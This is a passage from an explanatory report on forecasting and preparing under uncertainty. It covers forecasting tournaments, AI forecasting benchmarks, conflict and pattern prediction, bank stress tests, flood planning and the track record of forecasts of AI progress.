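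A year ahead, officials could rely on little beyond general patterns. Year-long projections from early 2022 soon went wrong, partly because the models differed on how immunity would fade. The last three rounds that Howerton and colleagues evaluated correctly projected further waves and their approximate size, but were less accurate about their timing. *Report 9*, published in March 2020, also warned that infections would rebound if Britain relaxed its measures before people were vaccinated, and a second wave came that autumn and winter. But it expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months, and Britain began vaccinating people less than nine months later.

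## Wars, elections and unrest: forecasting events and forecasting patterns

Epidemic forecasters could compare their numbers with new death counts every week. Political commentators rarely give numbers, and nobody can prove them wrong if they write only that a war "could well" break out. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking many people for probabilities on the same precisely worded questions.

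### How a forecasting tournament works

The organisers publish each question with a closing date and a rule for settling it. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which one question was what petrol would cost in Nairobi in November 2019. The rule specified which database the organisers would check and on which weekdays. Participants divide 100% among the possible answers and can change their forecasts as news arrives. Once the answer is known, the organisers calculate Brier scores and average them over days and questions.

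Organisers usually combine the forecasts too. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used only the latest 72% of forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often. Martin then moved the average p away from 50%:

adjusted forecast = p^1.5 ÷ (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5).

The adjustment raises an average forecast of 80% to 89%. The usual reason for it is that each person knows only part of the evidence, so the average is too cautious. None of the machine-learning methods Martin tried was more accurate than this combined forecast.

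### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting probabilities from political experts in the 1980s, mostly for events one to five years ahead, and published the results in a 2005 book. Experts did little better in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic figures more accurately than forecasts based on past frequencies. Many readers concluded that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and point out that the early study had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

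Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts partly by training people to avoid common errors of judgement and by putting the most accurate 2% or so, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Martin reports that the project was more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information.

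The project's questions closed between 1 and 549 days after each forecast. One was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, which it did two months after that deadline. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. Skill could make up for about 200 days of lead time, at least on questions of this kind.

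### Twenty-five years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked 47 people about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power after at least one test. The 1997 group also judged whether certain borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues could score all the answers by 2022. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

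| Subject and lead time | "No change" | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|:--|:--:|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

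The second baseline uses the actual frequency of changes as its forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Against this baseline, the experts' skill on nuclear weapons was about 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25. On borders, where expertise made no difference, skill fell from about 0.36 to 0.12 between the same two horizons.

The spread of nuclear weapons stayed predictable for longest. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to the others. A likely reason is that a bomb programme takes years, needs known materials and leaves traces, whereas a sudden revolution or collapse of central power can move a border. Tetlock and colleagues similarly suggest that the physics of building a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession.

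But only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was fairly calm. On average, the experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the non-experts. The experts scored better because no such war broke out by 2007, and would have scored worse if one had.

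Long lead times also require some arithmetic. If the risk of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who gave a five-year risk of at least 10% raised it by less than this for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the increase that a constant risk implies.

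### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters on short-term questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals had won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

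Most bots are not this good. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The questions also had short lead times. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring round covered events between January and May, such as Tesla's first-quarter car deliveries.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has longer lead times. It takes some yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and generates others from data, for instance whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by 10% (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Forecasters answer each data question for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. In July 2026, the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable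 from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

The announcement gave no separate results by lead time. The first forecasts date from 2024, so those for three years or more have not yet come due. Nobody knows yet whether AI systems can match Tetlock's nuclear experts at 10 or 25 years. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

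Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a further objection: an AI system can get a decent score on the prediction-market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but *The copier line* supports the point with data. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying cannot explain the results on the data questions, where AI systems had matched superforecasters by May.

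### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Conflict researchers have built statistical systems that cover many countries at once. ViEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for map squares about 55 km wide. It distinguishes violent places from quiet ones well, largely because places with recent fighting usually see more of it, but first outbreaks are much harder to forecast.

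Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war this year. Next year 18 of those wars continue, and two new ones begin. A forecast of no change is right about 96 countries and identifies 18 of next year's 20 wars, but misses both new ones. Now suppose a better system warns of war in the ten peaceful countries that seem most at risk, and one of the two new wars begins there. Nine of its ten warnings are false alarms, but it catches four times as many new wars as picking ten peaceful countries at random would on average.

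The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting war in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. They found that changes in the topics newspapers cover give some warning of it. Even a warning that is usually wrong can be worth having if the response costs much less than the disaster, as with flood relief. Sending mediators to ten countries may cost little compared with one civil war.

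### Hayek's case for predicting patterns

In the 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek argued that in some fields we can make only pattern predictions, because nobody can collect all the facts that a more specific prediction needs. An astronomer can predict an eclipse from a few measurements, but a price depends on what millions of people know, own and want. An economist who knows how these things are related, but not their values, can predict only the general pattern. For example, the economist can predict that holding rents far below the market level will lead to a shortage of flats, but not which families will fail to find one.

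Hayek's argument assumes less than Kauffman's, because it requires only that the facts are too many to gather, not that nobody could list the possibilities. Hayek accepted that a theory that predicts only patterns rules out fewer outcomes and is therefore harder to refute. Evolutionary theory doesn't predict which species will appear next, but a horse giving birth to a winged foal would contradict it.

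Critics can reply that a forecast of a pattern may rule out so little that it never fails. "Tensions will grow" is true of almost any decade if the author chooses the tensions afterwards. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving found this problem common in old long-range forecasts, though some were precise. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was about 3% too high.

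### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Peter Turchin, a scientist who studies history with mathematical models, predicted growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. The theory behind the forecast, which builds on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, describes three pressures:

1. Wages fall behind economic growth, and living standards stagnate for much of the population. Discontent spreads most easily where many people are young and live in cities.
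2. The rich grow richer and more numerous, and universities produce more graduates. The number of powerful positions hardly grows, so some ambitious people who miss out turn against the existing order and organise the discontented.
3. The state runs up debts and loses public trust, which makes it less able to calm or suppress unrest.

Turchin measured these pressures with figures such as wages relative to GDP per person, competition for elite positions, and public debt combined with distrust of government. Multiplying the three gives an index of political stress, so a 30% rise in each multiplies the index by 1.3³, or about 2.2. He also noted that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another peak around 2020.

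Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in 2020. They found in an international archive of political events that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other large western European countries. The forecast succeeded in one respect, since Turchin had published it ten years earlier and a forecast of no change would have missed the rise.

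The forecast is weaker evidence for the theory. The 2010 letter did not say which measure of instability would rise or by how much, and the forecaster helped score the forecast. The model behind it used American data, so the European half had less support. Protests also spread in many other parts of the world in the 2010s, beginning with the Arab uprisings. Smartphones and social media could have made protests easier to organise everywhere, and easier for journalists to notice.

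Suppose we had given the theory a 20% chance of being right in 2010. If it was right, unrest had a 90% chance of rising, and if it was wrong, 50%. After the rise, the theory's chance of being right is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31.

So a correct forecast of direction should raise our confidence from 20% to 31%. Even that increase is too large if we noticed the forecast only because it came true. If five people with worthless theories each tossed a coin to predict whether unrest would rise or fall, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was right.

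A better test would be to calculate the stress index for 30 countries in advance and see whether unrest grows most where the index is highest. Social media have reached nearly all countries, so their spread alone would not predict the same ranking.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted a pattern for the whole world. The team's computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, growth continues until resources become so costly to extract that industry declines, and food production and population later fall too. Other runs assumed better technology or deliberate limits on growth. The team presented the runs as possible courses of events, not exact predictions.

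In 2008 Graham Turner found that the standard run matched the first 30 years of real data better than the other runs did. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model and found that two fitted best. One assumes twice the original resources and still ends in collapse. In the other, new technology prevents a collapse, but growth still stops.

This is a long record, but it hardly distinguishes the scenarios, because they differ little before about 2020. Someone who had extended the trends of 1970 would also have predicted decades of growth in population and industry. The standard run differs from that forecast in predicting a later decline, and its agreement with the data during the years of growth is little evidence that the decline will follow.

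### Making a pattern prediction testable

Both cases can be judged by the same ratio:

strength of the evidence = (probability of the outcome if the theory is right) ÷ (probability of the outcome if a rival is right).

The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, in the example for Turchin's theory. It is close to 1 for the World3 scenarios before 2020, so those data do not support one side over the other.

To calculate this ratio, the forecaster has to name an indicator, because otherwise a supporter can count riots while a critic counts civil wars. They also have to give a direction, and preferably a minimum size, since almost every indicator moves a little. They have to set a period, or supporters can always say that a failed forecast hasn't come true yet. Someone also has to work out what a rival hypothesis predicts for the same indicator and period. If both hypotheses predict the same thing, the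 test can't distinguish between them, however precise the forecast is.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools agree on such tests in advance and bet their reputations on them. Suppose sceptics see a 10% chance that experts will clearly beat non-experts at forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and optimists a 50% chance. If the experts do win, the result favours the optimists by a factor of 5. Each side also has to say beforehand how much a given result would change its mind.

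In 1980, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet money on a forecast of this kind. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer, while Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes. They agreed that Ehrlich would win if the combined price of five metals, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990. It fell by more than half, and Ehrlich paid. The bet had an indicator, a direction, a period and a rival hypothesis, but it covered only one decade. Economists who later repeated the calculation for other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

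## Bank stress tests and flood defences: preparing without a forecast

Ehrlich and Simon had to predict whether metal prices would rise or fall. People who prepare for a disaster can sometimes do so without a forecast. A regulator can work out whether a bank would survive a fall in house prices without knowing whether prices will fall. A stress test does this by assuming a severe scenario and calculating the bank's losses.

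### How a bank stress test runs

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) divides a stress test into four parts: the loans and investments at risk, the scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the result. The usual measure is capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. Losses reduce capital first, and a bank whose capital runs out is insolvent.

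Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of deposits and other debts, and therefore $8 billion of capital. The scenario is a two-year recession in which house prices fall by a quarter. The model gives these losses, in billions of dollars:

| Asset | Amount | Loss rate | Loss |
|:--|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| Mortgages | 50 | 6% | 3 |
| Business loans | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
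| Total | 100 | | 6 |

The bank also earns $2 billion during the recession, so

remaining capital = 8 + 2 − 6 = $4 billion.

If the regulator requires at least $5 billion to remain, the bank must raise another $1 billion now. The result depends on the model as much as on the scenario. With loss rates half as high, the same recession would leave $7 billion, and the bank would pass.

### False comfort before 2008

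On 19 August 2008, the IMF wrote of Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks failed within two months. Borio and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, knew of no system-wide stress test anywhere that had detected the danger before the crisis.

They put much of the blame on the models. Most treated damage as roughly proportional to the size of the shock and left out most of the ways trouble spreads. For example, a bank that sells assets to raise cash pushes down their price, which causes losses at other banks. Without such effects, only an enormous shock could produce a crisis in the model, but real crises rarely follow shocks that large. Borio and colleagues looked at 43 banking crises in 30 countries and found that, on average, output shrank only after the crisis had begun.

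The starting figures were misleading too. During a boom, few borrowers default and asset prices are high, so banks look strongest just when they have taken the most risk. Scenarios copied from history did not make up for this. Alfaro and Drehmann found in *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009) that the vast majority of them were too mild unless the economy was already weak.

Even a stress test with an extreme scenario could underestimate losses if it modelled a product wrongly. Securities made from bundles of home loans were too new to have been through a crisis, so testers often treated them like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues reconstructed such a test, using the highest default rates ever recorded for those bonds and cutting the price of securities that did not default by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Securities of every rating except the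 highest did much worse than the test assumed.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen tried to separate the faults in one such test, run by OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two American companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in 2008. From 2002, OFHEO required them to hold enough capital to survive ten bad years. Both met this requirement in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and the rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

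OFHEO had fitted its model to mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The scenario was also too mild. It assumed house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. It also assumed prices would rise for the first two and a half years, when new loans become most likely to default.

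Frame and colleagues reran the test on the companies' main type of mortgage. They used both the original model and one that they re-estimated every quarter and gave extra information, such as local unemployment. They also replaced OFHEO's scenario with the actual fall in house prices. The table shows when projected losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum of capital:

| Model | OFHEO's scenario | Actual fall in prices |
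|:--|:--:|:--:|
| Original | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with extra information | late 2007 | second half of 2006 |

Either change alone would have brought the warning forward by most of a year, and both together by about two years. OFHEO's failure to update the model is easier to criticise than its choice of scenario, because new data arrived every quarter but nobody could have known the right scenario in advance. Frame and colleagues add that a test can be sound even if its scenario proves too mild, because enough capital to survive anything might cost more than it is worth.

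Updating the test would not have fixed all its problems. Even the improved test implied that the companies could have survived the same fall in house prices two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The test covered only loans already on the books, while more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. To include future loans, OFHEO would have had to guess how many the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be.

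One possible reason for the neglect is that the law made OFHEO publish the whole model, so any important change required a cumbersome official procedure. Publication is an issue again in the annual tests of large banks now run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Outsiders may spot errors in a published model, but banks may also move into assets whose risks it understates. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but delays warnings. If a bank's projected loss of capital jumps from 2% to 6%, the two-year average is only 4%.

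According to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, the large banks' combined capital fell by less in that year's test than in any other since a reform in 2020. This may mean that the banks were safer, but good test results before 2008 were not a sign of safety.

### The American tests of 2009

Stress tests worked much better once the crisis had started. In February 2009, US supervisors began testing the 19 largest banking groups against a recession deeper than most economists expected. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) projected that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. It assumed that they would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, more than American banks had lost in any two years since 1920, including the Great Depression.

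Earnings, after additions to reserves, would cover about $363 billion of the losses. Nine groups already had enough capital for the rest. The other ten needed $185 billion more in common equity, but by May they had cut this shortfall to $75 billion, mainly by selling assets and restructuring their capital. Supervisors published the result for each group and gave those with a shortfall six months to fill it. The government offered capital to any that could not raise it from investors.

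Frame and colleagues report that observers widely considered the exercise credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. Borio and colleagues explain that in a crisis, supervisors can see which loans are going bad, and nobody needs persuading that a severe scenario is possible. Publishing the results also shows customers which banks are sound, and this can prevent the kind of panic Merton described. But the offer of public money makes it hard to say how much of the success was due to the test. Borio and colleagues think a test during a crisis cannot be credible without such support.

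### Letting firms react to one another

Most stress tests examine each bank separately, although what one firm does in a crisis affects the others. The Bank of England (2024) instead tested about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms together. It described two weeks of severe market turmoil and asked each firm what it would do, then ran a second round that took account of their first answers.

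In the exercise, actions that made sense for individual firms made the shock worse for everyone. Funds that needed cash tried to sell company bonds much faster than anybody was willing to buy them. The market for British government bonds kept working, though further sales would soon have exceeded what banks were willing to buy. Many funds also expected to borrow more cash against their bonds than the banks intended to lend them.

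Borio and colleagues had doubted that such exercises could measure the risk to a whole system. Firms have reasons to give flattering answers, and combining the answers into a reliable prediction is very hard. These are good reasons to distrust any particular price in the exercise. The mismatch over lending is more convincing, because the plans of the funds and the banks conflict whatever happens to prices.

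### Robust decision making

Some decisions have to last through many possible futures, such as how high to build a flood wall. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a method for these decisions in the 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. It is meant for deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. The method, called robust decision making, has four steps:

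1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the available plans, the uncertain factors and what would count as an acceptable result.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors.
3. The analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. In the end, they favour a plan that does acceptably in most futures over one that is best in a single expected future.

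Lempert and colleagues later used the method with a water agency near Los Angeles. They found that the agency's plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced supplies from elsewhere. The agency could then watch for those three conditions and prepare for them without agreeing on a climate forecast.

In this invented example, a town compares two protection plans under three possible rises in sea level. The figures are net benefits in millions of dollars, and the town considers anything above 40 acceptable.

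| Plan | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Average |
|:--|:--:|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| Low wall | 100 | 90 | 5 | 65 |
| Wide foundations, raised later if needed | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The low wall is better on average if the three futures are equally likely, but it fails if the rise is large. The plan with wide foundations is more robust because it is acceptable in all three futures. Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future, and the greatest possible regret is also lower for the wide foundations, at 30 compared with 45 for the low wall.

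The town can also work out how likely a large rise must be for the low wall to lose its advantage on average. If the other two futures are equally likely, this threshold is 40%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 30% can therefore agree that the low wall does better on average, and discuss whether the town could cope with the bad case.

In *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, Spitz and Desbiey count AI's effects on society among the cases of deep uncertainty. They cite Lempert for the view that analysts should support robust choices where meaningful prediction is impossible. A robust choice can be costly, however. In the example, if the sea rises only a little, the town will have given up $30 million of benefits for protection it did not need.

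### The Thames Estuary plan

A plan can also change as the future becomes clearer. Britain's Environment Agency took this approach in Thames Estuary 2100, its 2012 plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods. The planners did not know how far the sea would rise by 2100, so they checked their options against rises of up to 2.7 metres. They arranged these options in sequences called adaptive pathways. The agency first maintains the existing walls and the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that has protected London since the early 1980s. It can raise the walls later, and then either improve the barrier or build a new one downstream. The plan calls for setting land aside so that a new barrier remains possible.

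The agency watches signposts such as sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier has to close. It needs to act well before the defences reach their limit, because a new barrier takes decades to plan and build. A simple version of the rule is

sea level at which to decide = limit of the defences − (fastest plausible rise per year × years needed to build).

The agency has to decide on a new barrier once the sea has risen 30 cm if the existing defences can handle a rise of 60 cm, the barrier takes 30 years and the sea could rise 1 cm a year. The sea would reach that level after 30 years at 1 cm a year and after 60 years at half that speed. A decision fixed for year 40 would be ten years too late in the fast case and 20 years earlier than necessary in the slow one.

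This approach still needs a forecast, but only for the 30 years of building, not a whole century. The real plan also contains dates, which the agency treats as estimates. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

Signposts can mislead if they vary a lot from year to year. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, and far less often in the next few winters. Average sea level changes more steadily, so it is a better guide to the long-term trend. Adaptive pathways also depend on the warning arriving early enough. Planners have decades to respond to sea-level rise, but a bank can lose its depositors within days, so it needs its capital before a crisis starts.

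### Can scenarios be trusted?

Scenarios contain only what their designers can imagine and are willing to take seriously. Before the crisis, the gap between two interest rates that banks watch closely was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. Borio and colleagues doubt that anyone would have accepted a scenario in which it rose above 3 points, as it later did. Simulating thousands of futures does not solve this problem, because the computer varies only the factors that somebody has put into the model, so every simulation would omit the inventions that Kauffman says cannot be described in advance.

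Preparations can still help against dangers that nobody listed. A bank that raised capital for a property crash can use it to absorb losses from a pandemic. Planners can also run a reverse stress test, which starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to possible causes. This makes it harder to dismiss a danger just because it seems unlikely, though planners still have to think of the causes.

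Critics also object that choosing the futures implicitly assigns probabilities to them. In the example of the two walls, the low wall is acceptable in two futures out of three. If the analysts split the small rise into ten slightly different ones, the low wall becomes acceptable in 11 out of 12, although nothing about the sea has changed. The definition of "acceptable" also affects the count. If the town required $55 million, each plan would pass in two of the three original futures.

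Defenders of robust decision making can reply that the share of futures in which a plan succeeds is not a probability, and that the useful result is the list of conditions under which the plan fails. The 40% threshold does not depend on how many versions of a small rise the analysts include, provided they keep the total probability of a small rise the same. But decision-makers still have to judge whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of preparing for them, although the method makes this judgement easier to see.

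The evidence that scenario work improves decisions is thin. The best-known success is at the oil company Shell, whose planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. This is a single case, and people remember it because the scenario came true. Detailed stories can also distort judgement. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood from any cause anywhere in North America, which is impossible because the second event includes the first.

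Supporters can fairly answer that crises are too rare for a convincing trial, and that relying on a single forecast has a poor record too, as the missed recessions show. Neither point is evidence that scenarios work, but parts of the method can be tested. Researchers can put the actual conditions into a stress test afterwards and compare its projected losses with the real ones, much as Howerton and colleagues did with epidemic scenarios. If the model fails even with the right scenario, writing more imaginative scenarios won't fix it.

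### Testing the financial system against AI

In January 2026, a committee of the British parliament urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, as Gerace (2026) reported in *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*. The Bank of England replied in April that it was already running scenario analyses and simulations. According to Insurance Journal (2026), these would focus on herding, where AI trading agents all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. This resembles the crowding at El Farol, except that a wave of selling can force others to sell too.

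The Bank's current system-wide exercise includes some AI disruption. In its scenario, shares fall by 35% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) adds that AI companies lose value and AI development slows. But the main shock is a geopolitical crisis that disrupts supply chains. The exercise will not finish until 2027.

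A test focused more directly on AI is due in 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will examine how firms would cope with cyber incidents and interrupted services involving the most capable AI models, and how quickly they could restore those services. The authorities planned a separate exercise for December 2026 to practise responding to several such incidents at once. In the United States, Federal Reserve staff are using models to generate AI scenarios, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Builds Plans for Best and Worst AI-Driven Economic Outcomes* (2026). The scenarios range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Pringle's *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (2026).

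These plans mostly treat a fall in AI shares and an AI-related cyber incident as separate events. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time, partly because AI is linking firms through shared lenders, technologies and suppliers. A bank with $4 billion of spare capital could survive a $3 billion loss from either event, but not both losses in the same month.

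## Forecasts of AI progress: the record so far

A regulator who writes an AI scenario has to make assumptions about how fast AI will improve and spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, separates what AI can do, how widely people use it and what it does to society. The delays between these can be long. American factories, for example, saw large productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after they began to adopt it. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

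A good record on one of these questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the others. Most forecasters in 2025 underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow, but they were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. Many of them came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, joined the panel that August. These are some of the results:

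| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|:--|:--|:--|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
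| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A task's length is the time a human professional needs to complete it. Most of the panel expected even less progress on both tests than Todd did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

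Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave a probability of about 81% or more that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts as solving the problem, a forecast of 81% has a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30% has a score of 0.49.

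The same institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022, with similar results. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had also given low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three other tests, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single miss. The mistakes were related, since anyone who underestimates the general pace of progress will be wrong on many questions at once.

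Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score doubles every six months, it rises from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees it go from 2% to 4% and adds two points every six months will predict only 10%.

Todd's scoring is somewhat biased towards finding underestimates, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. He could already count a forecast as too low if the outcome had passed it, but he couldn't count one as too high until the deadline. One of his own forecasts, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may still turn out too high. But this bias cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

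Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. In one survey, people predicted that AI would score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the actual score was 81%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five well-known public predictions as settled, only one of which came true. The failures include predictions that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for the attention they attracted are a poor sample. The site also counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a failure, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The studies of military forecasts disagreed for much the same reason.

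### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Unlike the scenarios in a stress test, it was partly meant as a forecast, and it contains many figures that can be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own work in February 2026 by asking how fast the world was moving through the scenario:

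pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took.

For example, a leading AI company in the scenario is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is roughly one third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year compared with a forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

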